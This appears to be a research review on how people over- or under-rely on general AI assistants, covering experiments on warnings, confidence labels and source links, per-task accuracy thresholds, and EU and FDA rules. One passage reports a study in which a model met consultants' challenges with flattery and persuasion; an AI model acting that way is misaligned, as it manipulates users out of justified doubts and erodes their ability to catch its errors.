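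Part of people's behaviour does look like tolerance of errors. With money at stake, they asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. The advice was no worse than before, so some people must have doubted it but not cared enough to act on their doubts when mistakes cost them no money.

It was a small part, though. Under the payment rule, answering made money on average only if a person had a better than even chance of being right. The average participant with AI would have lost 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for the average participant without it. Both would have done better to decline every question. In another experiment, where people got the advice without asking for it, those who stood to lose money still declined only 7% of the time.

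### Checking in real conversations

People may be more careful with questions of their own. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed, users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of their replies to checkable answers, and these challenges were concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five replies to checkable answers, users objected or asked for support in at least 70% of those replies. Of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, 14% were in this group, compared with 5.2% of those that began with writing. One reason may be that users can tell something is wrong when a program won't run, whereas a misleading paragraph can still read well.

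Many answers also gave users little to check. Biswas and Lin's software detected an appeal to research, experts or another authority in 31.9% of the answers. The true figure may be closer to 21%, because a small manual check found that about a third of these detections were wrong. Only about 1.5% of the saved answers included a link or another source users could open.

Claude users seem to check less when the result looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations from one week. When Claude produced a document, program or similar output, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. Anthropic suggests that people may see no need to check a polished result, but also that they may have tested it elsewhere, for example by running the program.

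Conversation logs cannot show how many errors users miss. Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were right, so if 20 of 100 answers were wrong and users questioned 29, those 29 could include every wrong answer or none.

### Noticing that a tool has got worse

A person who has learned how reliable a tool is may not notice when its reliability changes. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. The aid was right 75% or 90% of the time during training. Afterwards its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points, without warning. Participants checked each of its outputs and pressed a button if they thought the aid had got worse.

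The table shows the estimated fall in reliability, in percentage points, at which half of the participants would have reported a problem.

| Outputs seen since training | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 | 15.7 |
| 60 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

The figures for 20 outputs are extrapolations, since no aid lost more than 10 points. The 2.5-point figure also overstates how well people detected a decline. According to the fitted model, even when the aid had not changed, a typical participant had about a 31% chance of reporting a problem within 100 outputs with the 75% aid and about a 9% chance with the 90% aid. People were less ready to suspect the better aid, so by the end it had to decline further before they reported a problem.

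Someone who has seen 20 outputs can miss a fall in reliability without being careless. An aid that is right 90% of the time makes an average of two errors in 20 outputs, and one that is right 80% of the time makes four. But by chance, the better aid will also make four or more errors in about 13% of runs of 20.

These participants had been told to watch for a decline, and they could see the screens. Someone who uses an assistant would find a decline harder to notice. If she asks it 300 questions a year, spread evenly over 30 subjects, she gets ten answers on each. Even if she found out which were wrong, ten answers would be too few to notice a modest decline in one subject.

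### Why errors may be harder to see in a general assistant

Fluent writing is one possible reason. The effect of longer explanations fits this idea, and so do experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, where people discussed science and logic questions with a language model. These conversations changed people's answers more than seeing only the model's answer did. In the first experiment, the model was about as persuasive when it argued for a false answer as for a true one. In a later experiment, it persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers.

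An assistant that nearly always answers gives users few signs of where it is weak. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that most leading models rarely decline. It also explains that they can't withhold their errors without losing correct answers. In one example, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% would mean discarding more than half of the right answers. In the tests at NYU Langone, UpToDate's clinical tool declined far more queries than the general models did, so its users had a clearer sign of its limits. The tests did not measure whether those users noticed more of its errors.

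People also tend to ask about things they don't know. For *How people check Claude's work*, Anthropic asked 129 people on its training courses, and lack of expertise in the subject was the biggest barrier to checking. A little knowledge may not be enough. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who considered themselves more knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the model's answers on it. This barrier depends on the user as well as the tool. A doctor may spot a bad answer from a clinical tool, but the worker is probably no better at spotting a mistake in her tax program than in ChatGPT.

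The effect of feedback has the clearest experimental support. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, when participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had been right so far persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a good record gave the model no advantage. Many uses of a general assistant provide no such feedback, but specialized tools can lack it too. A mistake in a tax return may stay hidden for years, whichever kind of tool made it.

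No study appears to have tested any of these four reasons (fluent writing, the variety of tasks, users' lack of knowledge and the lack of feedback) by comparing a general assistant with a specialized tool. A specialized chatbot can be just as fluent as a general one. The variety of tasks is most closely tied to generality, but it has the least direct evidence.

People sometimes rely too little on automated aids. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 people used a diagnostic aid in a detection task, and they fell furthest short of the best possible use of it when it was most reliable. The aid was narrow, but the task also differed from asking a chatbot for advice, so we can't attribute the contrast with the other experiments to specialization.

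### Errors that people notice and accept

People sometimes rely on a model even when they know it makes errors. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, some participants learned that the model had been wrong in all four of their conversations. It still persuaded them 61% of the time on a fifth question, and afterwards they rated it as often wrong. The researchers had picked a fifth question that each person was very unsure about, so participants had little to lose by changing their answer. They may also have found that particular argument convincing despite the model's record.

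People who object to an answer can be talked out of their objections. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which consultants tried to expose a model's mistakes, and the model responded with flattery and other attempts to persuade them. Axios also reports on research that found service workers didn't check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. This resembles the earlier example of a worker who skips checking because errors harm her less than they harm her employer, and it could happen with a specialized tool too.

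## What helps people match their reliance to an assistant's accuracy on each task?

Source links have the best evidence for helping people tell an assistant's right answers from its wrong ones, but most people don't open them. Warnings sometimes help, mainly when people can see the right answer for themselves. Hardly any methods help people learn how an assistant's accuracy varies by task, which users of a general assistant particularly need to know.

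### Less reliance is not always better

Suppose someone asks an assistant 100 questions and it gets 80 right. At first she follows 90% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. Then she reads a warning that the assistant makes mistakes, and follows only 70%. When she rejects an answer, she works out her own, which is just as likely to be right whether or not the assistant's was.

| | Right answers she follows | Wrong answers she follows | Final score if she is right 50% of the time alone | Final score if she is right 80% of the time alone |
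|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 77 | 80 |
| Warning | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 71 | 80 |
| Help in spotting errors | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 81 | 86 |

The warning reduces the number of wrong answers she follows from 18 to 14, which would count as a success in a study that measured only overreliance. But she also rejects 16 more right answers. She now answers 20 more questions herself, which leaves her score unchanged if she is as accurate as the assistant and lowers it if she is less accurate. The warning would raise her score only if she were more accurate than the assistant, and then she would score even higher by answering every question herself.

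The last row of the table shows better discrimination, meaning a wider gap between the share of right answers she follows and the share of wrong answers she follows. With or without the warning, she follows both equally often, so the gap is zero. When she gets help spotting errors, the gap is 40 percentage points. A survey of how much people trust an assistant can't measure this gap.

### Before people use the assistant

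Most people expect too much of an imperfect tool, so its maker can try to correct their expectations before they use it. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested three ways to do this with a scheduling assistant that highlights meeting requests in emails. An accuracy indicator showed a half-filled gauge marked 50%. A set of examples showed which sentences the assistant would treat as requests. A slider let people choose between more highlights, some of them false, and fewer highlights, which would miss some requests.

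In the first study, people who had seen the gauge expected about 68% accuracy, compared with 79% among those who hadn't. The gauge brought expectations closer to the truth, but people still expected the system to be right far more often than the gauge showed.

In a second study, 325 people used the assistant to handle 20 emails. Both versions were right on ten, but one made eight false highlights and missed two meeting requests, while the other made two false highlights and missed eight requests. People rated the version with more false highlights about 13 percentage points more accurate and were more willing to use it. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that people can easily ignore a false highlight, but when the assistant misses a request, they have to read the email closely and enter the meeting by hand.

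The emails may explain part of the difference. The error counts imply that people with the less popular version received 13 real meeting requests and the other group received seven, so the first group had more meetings to schedule regardless of the version they used.

The three techniques made people more accepting of the version that missed more requests, raising its average rating from 4.56 to 5.23 out of 7. They made no significant difference to acceptance of the other version, which had disappointed people less. The slider had the clearest effect, even though moving it apparently changed nothing, because the researchers had already decided which version each person would use. Lower expectations made people more content with the same errors, but those who saw one of the techniques did the task no better or faster than those who saw none.

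General disclaimers can leave even trust unchanged. In *AI talking science* (Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 508 people in Germany read a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be poor. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. More than half of the participants failed a check on whether they had noticed the information about data sources, but leaving them out of the analysis didn't change the result. The answers were all correct, so lowering trust would have made people's judgements worse.

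Warnings worked better in three experiments by Vicente and Matute (2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*). Participants classified images of fictional tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. An AI advised them on the first 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of which had the same mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. In the first experiment, some participants read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two, some read that AI can be biased and make mistakes.

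| Experiment | Errors with AI, no warning | Errors with AI, warning | Errors after AI, no warning | Errors after AI, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 13% | 19% | 7% |
| 2 | 30% | 17% | 28% | 14% |
| 3 | 35% | 32% | 24% | 15% |

The table covers only the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. The errors people made after the AI was removed show how much of its bias they had adopted. Warned participants made fewer errors in every comparison, but not all the differences were statistically significant. In the third experiment, warned and unwarned people did not differ significantly at either stage. Vicente and Matute still think the warning protected people in that experiment, because only the unwarned group ended up significantly worse than people who had never had the AI. This is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the warned and unwarned groups would be.

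In the first experiment, the warning seems to have helped people tell when the AI was wrong, since they made fewer errors where it was wrong and did no worse where it was right. But the task was easy. In the third experiment, people working without the AI misclassified only 4% of the samples that it got wrong. Participants could see the answer for themselves, so the warning only had to prompt them to look. The worker asking about overtime pay can't tell from the chatbot's reply whether it has the tax rule right, so even after a warning she would have to look the rule up.

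Knowing roughly how often an AI is wrong isn't enough either. In the first experiment, people who received no accuracy figure estimated afterwards that 22% of the recommendations had been wrong. Their estimate was closer to the true 17% than that of either group that was given a figure, yet they followed the wrong recommendations most often.

### With each answer

An indicator beside each answer could show people which answers to doubt. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) compared several such indicators in a study of 5,151 US adults. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers had no indicator, while others had a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or icons with a sentence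 about how far the sources agreed.

People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. The average ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The confidence marking therefore influenced ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and both effects were small.

Confidence indicators may still be useful despite this result. The researchers put high and low confidence on right and wrong answers alike, so the indicators couldn't help anyone spot an error. If a real assistant's confidence matched its accuracy, even a small response to it would help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The experiment shows that an inaccurate indicator can mislead people.

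Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points on average if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Trust fell more overall after high-confidence answers than after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error more harshly, though participants had also trusted the confident answers slightly more to begin with.

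People trusted the medical answer less than the other two, whichever indicator it had. Each subject had both right and wrong answers, so this showed caution about medicine rather than an ability to spot bad medical answers. In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, compared with 59% for everyday questions.

Another problem is that people can interpret "confidence" differently. In interviews with eight people, some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was right. One thought she wouldn't need to check a very confident chatbot's answer because the chatbot had already done so, which means a score meant to guide her checking could lead her to skip it.

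Source links let people check an assistant's answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people used a model to help answer difficult questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers varied whether the model's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, three links, or both.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Difference, in points |
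|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Without explanations or links, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both. Links helped people tell the two apart, increasing agreement with right answers and reducing it with wrong ones.

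The design that best helps people tell the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones doesn't always help them get the most answers right, though. By these figures, people would get the most answers right with links alone if the assistant were right less than about 57% of the time. With a more accurate assistant, they would do better with both links and explanations, because they would follow more of its right answers than with links alone.

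The links in this experiment led to relevant and mostly accurate pages. Real assistants are less dependable. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that how often a chatbot cited sources did not correspond to its accuracy.

### Whether people open the links

Most people who could open links didn't. In the experiment with difficult questions, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) had 57 people read a chatbot's advice about coffee and heart health, and 38 of them opened no links. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge whether answers were accurate. The students were most active with ChatGPT, but even there they opened only about 12% of references.

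People say they are more careful than this. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they verified chatbots' answers at least some of the time. They may do this outside the chatbot, since searching online was one of the most common methods they named.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), when the model was wrong on difficult questions, people reached the right answer 19.5% of the time without links, 24.2% with links they didn't open, and 37.0% when they opened at least one. These results give limited support to the paper's suggestion that links may help more because the sources look credible than because people read them. Reading the sources seems to matter more, although people who open links may also be more careful in other ways.

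Getting people to open more source links may not be enough to help them judge when to rely on a chatbot. Degachi and colleagues gave their chatbot either a friendly or a scientific manner. People visited the source pages more often with the friendly version, but they agreed with it about as often and were no more accurate. The sample was small, and four people accounted for many of the visits. One participant said they had never used a chatbot's links because the point of a chatbot was "to get information in one place".

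A chatbot can instead show the evidence where people are already reading. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that analyses website visits. If it reports that 31.3% of a group of shoppers abandoned their carts, a user can hover over the figure to see that 67.3% added an item and 36% reached the checkout.

In one experiment, where all the claims were correct, 90 people rated them more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In another, where some claims contained errors, another 90 people rated the incorrect ones less accurate with the citations than with program code or no explanation. Both differences were in the right direction, although these are ratings rather than decisions. The method suits answers that come from a calculation. For a question about tax law, the nearest equivalent would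 be to show the sentence of official guidance that the answer depends on. People interviewed by Warren and colleagues asked for such excerpts.

### When the user decides

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a question before they can see or accept advice. One version, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* attributes to Buçinca and colleagues (2021), requires people to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Other versions add a delay or withhold a direct recommendation.

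Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of modifying an assistant's advice with 400 people. Participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could revise their answers. One group saw ordinary advice, another saw it with a disclaimer, and a third saw it with the model's most uncertain words highlighted. A fourth group saw guidance without the final answer, so they had to work it out themselves.

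The methods reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people rely less on all advice, including good advice, as in the warning example. The disclaimer helped people tell good advice from bad on the logic questions but not on the jar task. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and lowered people's opinion of the advice. Leaving out the answer made people better at relying on themselves in both tasks, but they took significantly longer.

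The experiment can't show whether answering before seeing any advice helps, because all participants did so, including those who saw ordinary advice. Bo and colleagues required this so that participants would engage with the questions as someone with a real problem would. They argue that people who see advice immediately may rely on it too much.

The extra effort may still be worthwhile. In the earlier tax example, rejecting a wrong answer saves the worker $24, while rejecting a right one costs her $6. Suppose a forced pause takes a dollar's worth of her time and the assistant is right 80% of the time. If she rejects no right answers, the pause is worthwhile when it helps her catch more than about a fifth of the errors. If it also leads her to reject one right answer in ten, she has to catch nearly a third of the errors. When little is at stake, as in choosing a recipe, even a brief pause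 could be more trouble than the errors it prevents.

### Differences between tasks

A single accuracy figure could describe the scheduling assistant, which did one job, but not a general assistant. The assistant in the earlier example was right on 95% of one half of the worker's questions and 65% of the other, and an overall figure of 80% would put her off using it at all. If the first half were about letters and the second about tax, separate figures would let her use it for letters and look elsewhere for tax.

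General disclaimers don't tell users which tasks an assistant is likely to get wrong. The warnings in Vicente and Matute's experiments didn't say where the AI failed either, although it failed on only one kind of sample. A warning that named that kind would have told participants which samples to check, but the experiments didn't include one.

The examples in the scheduling study suggested that the system might miss a vague request such as "Can we discuss in the morning?" People who saw the examples felt they understood the system better, but Kocielnik and colleagues did not test whether these people could predict its mistakes. A general assistant would need examples for many tasks, and people might draw the wrong conclusions about tasks the examples left out.

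Confidence indicators could spare users from having to learn which tasks an assistant does worse on, if the confidence shown were lower for those tasks. But an indicator can be accurate on average and wrong for every task. Suppose two-thirds of the answers marked "85% confident" are about letters, of which 95% are right, and the rest are about tax, of which 65% are right. Overall, 85% are right, but a user who relied on the marked figure would be too cautious about letters and too trusting about tax. A general assistant's confidence figures have to be accurate within each task to be useful.

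Links and cognitive forcing help people with single answers. Users would learn how accuracy differs between tasks only if they remembered how often their checks had found mistakes in each task. Giving each function its own voice, as Lopez and colleagues did, can show people where one function ends and another begins, but not how accurate each function is.

An accuracy record for each task could help even someone who can't judge individual answers. If the worker asks 100 questions about letters and 100 about tax, the assistant gets 95 of the letter questions and 65 of the tax questions right. Knowing this, she might follow all its answers about letters and none about tax. She would then follow 95 of the 160 right answers (59%) and only five of the 40 wrong ones (12.5%). None of these experiments gave people an accuracy record for each task. A company could test the idea by showing some users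 an overall record and others a record for each task, then comparing how many right and wrong answers each group follows.

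## How reliable should a general assistant be before it is released for a task?

A company should set a separate minimum accuracy for each kind of task, based on how much damage errors do and how many of them users catch. It should not rely only on users' willingness to delegate, because people also delegate when they haven't noticed the errors, and some errors harm people other than the user. Average accuracy across all tasks is also insufficient, since it can rise while the riskiest answers get no better.

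Developers usually release all of a general assistant's abilities to the public at once, so releasing it "for a task" means deciding how it will respond when someone asks for that kind of help.

### Should users set the standard?

The case for letting users decide is that they know things the company doesn't. The worker with overtime pay knows how much money is at stake, whether she will check the answer, and whether she would otherwise ask an accountant or guess. All of these affect the accuracy she needs, as the threshold formula showed. A single minimum accuracy would be too strict for some users and too lax for others.

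But users can only make this judgement well if they know how accurate the assistant is. Shekar and colleagues found that many people take poor medical answers to be valid. If such people keep asking medical questions, the company can't conclude that they accept the errors. The company could also make them more willing to delegate by making the answers longer, since longer explanations raise people's confidence without improving their judgement.

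Users may also ignore harm to others. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant whether he may keep a tenant's deposit, with the same costs and benefits to himself as in the tax example. Considering only these, he should act on unchecked answers if the assistant is right at least 84% of the time. If a wrong answer also costs the tenant $100, and the landlord's alternative would have harmed nobody, the assistant should be right at least 96% of the time. The tenant has no say in whether the landlord relies on the assistant. Gabriel and colleagues argue that assistants should follow principles suited to their domain, and that society should choose these principles through fair deliberation.

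People also try tasks that nobody has tested. They generalize from the answers they have seen, so a success at one task can lead them to delegate a harder one. Their willingness to delegate a task is not evidence that the assistant can do it. A company can learn from users what is at stake and what they would do without the assistant, but it has to measure accuracy itself.

### Why one average misleads

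Suppose 90% of requests to an assistant are routine and it gets 95% of them right. The other 10% are high-stakes, and it gets 70% of them right. Its average is 92.5%. If the company requires 93%, the assistant is half a point short overall but 23 points short on the high-stakes requests. The company could meet its requirement without improving the high-stakes answers, because raising routine accuracy to 96% would bring the average to 93.4%.

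The table compares two possible improvements, assuming that a routine error costs $2 and a high-stakes error costs $500.

| Version | Routine accuracy | High-stakes accuracy | Average | Loss per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 95% | 70% | 92.5% | $15,090 |
| Better at routine requests | 98% | 70% | 95.2% | $15,036 |
| Better at high-stakes requests | 95% | 95% | 95.0% | $2,590 |

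The version with the highest average causes almost six times as much loss as the version just below it.

The average also depends on what people ask. If the share of high-stakes requests doubled to 20%, perhaps during tax season, the current version's average would fall to 90% although the assistant hadn't changed. Weighting errors by how serious they are would rank the versions correctly. But better letters could still offset worse medical answers in the weighted average, even though the people who got those answers wouldn't benefit from the letters.

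### Setting a threshold for each task

The company first has to find out what people use the assistant for, which it can do by sorting a sample of real conversations. The categories need to be narrow. "Legal matters" would be too broad, since models can do much better in one area of law than in another. The company may also have to separate users, because a pharmacist who asks about a dose is more likely to spot a mistake than a parent.

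For each category, the company then estimates the loss from a wrong answer, including losses to other people, and the share of errors that users catch. People may check answers less than they say, so rather than asking users about this share, the company should show typical users some answers with known errors and count how many errors they find.

Next, the company tests the assistant on a random sample of real requests in each category. If the assistant answers all 59 requests in a sample without an error, the company can be 95% confident that its accuracy in that category is above 95%. Showing that accuracy is above 99% takes 299 requests without an error, and 99.9% takes almost 3,000. The most dangerous tasks therefore need the most testing, even if people seldom ask for them. The company also has to repeat the tests when it changes the model.

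The company can then compare the accuracy it measured with the accuracy each task requires. The next table uses invented figures, with the same benefit, cost of use and outside option as in the tax example. Checking the letter costs the user $1.

| Task | Loss from an error | Errors users catch | Accuracy required | Accuracy in tests | Possible decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a letter | $5 | 90% | 43% | 95% | Release |
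| Explaining a tax rule | $20 | None | 84% | 80% | Add a check by quoting the official guidance |
| Calculating a deduction | $200 | None | 98% | 90% | Restrict the assistant to explaining, and leave the sum to a tax calculator |
| Choosing a child's drug dose | $5,000 | None | 99.9% | 97% | Refer the user to a pharmacist |

A dollar value for harm to a child is crude, but any plausible figure would require near-perfect accuracy.

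Adding a check works only if people use it. With the costs in the tax example, the assistant would pass if the quoted guidance helped users catch 80% of its errors, but not if they caught only 20%.

The company should also test referrals because AI models have done poorly at directing people to local legal services. Sending someone to an office that has closed may be no safer than giving an uncertain answer.

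### Thresholds for nurses

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, calculated how accurate an AI would have to be for different nurses and tasks. The model is simple:

error rate = share of the AI's advice the nurse follows × share of the advice that is wrong

If 10.6% of an AI's advice is wrong and a nurse follows 94% of the advice, she makes an error in about 10% of her decisions. The table shows how accurate the AI must be to keep her error rate below a chosen level.

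| Nurse and task | Errors below 5% | Errors below 10% | Errors below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, complex task | 94.9% | 89.4% | 77.9% |
| Novice, simple task | 92.5% | 84.5% | 67.0% |
| Ten years' experience, complex task | 94.2% | 87.9% | 74.0% |
| Ten years' experience, simple task | 90.9% | 80.6% | 53.9% |

Tajima estimated how reliance rises with accuracy from three experiments, none involving nurses, in which 3,502 online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. The experiments measured reliance by how often the workers' answers agreed with the AI's. On a yes-or-no question, people who ignore the AI will still agree with it much of the time, so the figures may overstate reliance.

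Tajima assumed on theoretical grounds that experienced nurses follow less advice and that everyone follows more of it when a task is complex. The data didn't show either effect. Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative and says their order is more informative than their exact values, but the differences between the rows, including their order, come from these assumptions.

The 89.4% figure for novices has a narrow 95% confidence interval, from about 88% to 90%, mostly because of arithmetic. A nurse who followed all of an AI's advice would need it to be right 90% of the time to keep her errors at 10%, and novices in the model follow nearly all of the advice.

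The basic model also assumes that a nurse who rejects the AI's advice is always right. Tajima tested a version in which the nurse can be wrong. For novices on complex tasks, the required accuracy barely changed, rising to 91.7% if they were right 60% of the time on their own. For experienced nurses on simple tasks, no AI could keep errors below 10% if the nurses were right 70% of the time or less on their own, because they would sometimes overrule even a perfect AI. If nurses are more likely to reject wrong advice than right advice, the required accuracy falls considerably.

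A fixed error target ignores how well nurses do without the AI. Tajima cites a study in which health workers identified a wound problem correctly 79% of the time. In the fuller version of the model, if novices did equally well unaided, an AI that was right 85% of the time would reduce their errors on complex tasks from about 21% to 15%. The AI would fail a 10% error target even though patients would be better off with it.

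Tajima assumes that general models are 50% to 70% accurate and concludes that they fall well short of what novices need on complex tasks. That range comes from papers published in 2024, so it is a poor guide to current models. The simulation does support setting different thresholds for different users and tasks, and Tajima suggests extra verification or a second clinician's review where an AI falls short. A hospital would need to measure how much its own nurses rely on the AI before using any of the numbers.

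### The EU's rules on intended purpose

Under the European Union's AI Act, many of a company's duties depend on a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. A system intended for certain uses in fields such as employment, education or access to essential services normally counts as "high-risk". Some minor uses, such as narrow procedural tasks, do not count as high-risk unless the system profiles people.

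The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. They must also test each system against "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance to suit its intended purpose, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These requirements resemble a reliability threshold for each task, but they don't specify a percentage.

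The duties don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed fields, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

A general assistant is hard to fit into this scheme because its maker may not name a specific purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. The guidelines are not binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt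 a final version by the end of 2026.

Suppose three products use the same model and rank five job applicants in the same order. The first is a recruitment tool, so it is high-risk. The second is an assistant that its maker advertises for any office work, so it would also be high-risk under the draft. The third is probably not high-risk, because its maker has clearly excluded recruitment everywhere it describes the product. But an employer who sets up the third product to screen applicants changes its purpose and can take on the provider's duties.

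Different authorities may also supervise general assistants and specialized tools. The amended AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes the EU's AI Office responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office would usually supervise ChatGPT, while a national authority would usually supervise a small company's recruitment tool built on an OpenAI model.

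The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply whatever products companies build from them. These rules mainly concern documentation and, for the most capable models, large-scale risks. They don't set a minimum accuracy for answers about tax or medicine.

The list of high-risk uses also omits some tasks where mistakes can be costly. For example, it doesn't appear to include explaining the overtime exemption to a taxpayer, although a wrong answer could lead to a penalty.

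### US rules on health software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, also starts from intended use. It classifies software for clinical decisions by its purpose rather than its underlying technology, according to the Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026).

In January 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents on products that can avoid regulation as medical devices. One covers decision support for health professionals. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* explains that clinicians must be able to understand the recommendations and independently review the basis for them. The other covers low-risk wellness products, which must avoid claims that imply diagnosis or treatment. The guidance has no legal force of its own. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point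 out that neither document specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented both as a way to promote AI innovation.

A reference tool that tells doctors "This dose of blood pressure medicine is probably too high" and shows the evidence behind its answer may not be a medical device, but a program that gives the same answer and is sold to patients for adjusting their own doses probably is. A wellness app that gave this answer would probably lose its exemption, whatever its label. It is less clear how a general assistant would be classified.

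Setting different reliability standards for doctors and patients makes some sense, because people who can check an answer can use a less accurate tool. But clinicians may miss most errors even when they can check the answers, as the one clinician studied by Huang and colleagues appeared to. A rule that assumes effective review could therefore allow tools that are too unreliable.

The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal to assess risk by how far the software directs or takes action, and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. A manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, even if another company supplied the model. The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale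 in return for close monitoring afterwards.

The paper doesn't settle which functions count as medical devices, the question that matters most for general assistants. It also isn't draft guidance, and Covington expects formal policy could take months or years. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments.

MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the US market currently uses generative AI in a regulated way, even as consumer tools multiply. People can already ask a general assistant about their medication dose, but a company that wants to sell a medical device that answers the same question must first satisfy the FDA.

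### Should general assistants meet specialist standards?

The main argument for equal standards is that a wrong dose does the same harm whichever tool suggests it. If only specialized tools had to meet a standard, a company could avoid it by no longer calling its product "medical". Companies that tested their tools for a particular use would then have higher costs than companies that didn't. Users also can't easily make up for the missing tests. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best equipped to evaluate their products.

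One argument against requiring a general assistant to pass a specialist's test on every task before release is the cost of testing. A company can test a dose calculator thoroughly, but an assistant may handle thousands of kinds of request, and its maker might block many harmless uses if each kind had to be tested. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would have to follow the rules, but the risk of delay is real. Applying the requirement first to tasks where errors do the most harm would reduce that risk.

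Another argument is that people who lose access to an assistant may not turn to anything better. Suppose an assistant answers a kind of medical question correctly 90% of the time and a specialized tool does so 97% of the time. If the assistant stopped answering, some users would switch to the specialized tool, and the rest would guess and be right half the time. Users would get more right answers overall only if more than 85% of them switched. The company could estimate how many would switch by declining to answer a small random group of users, with their consent, and later asking what they did instead.

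Matching existing specialized products could be a weak requirement, given how often Westlaw AI was wrong about unemployment law. It would be better to base the reliability threshold on the harm an error does, the checks users actually make, and the alternatives they have. Two tools that are the same in these respects should have to meet the same threshold. Serving people who would otherwise go without help could justify a lower threshold, for a free specialized tool as well as a general assistant.
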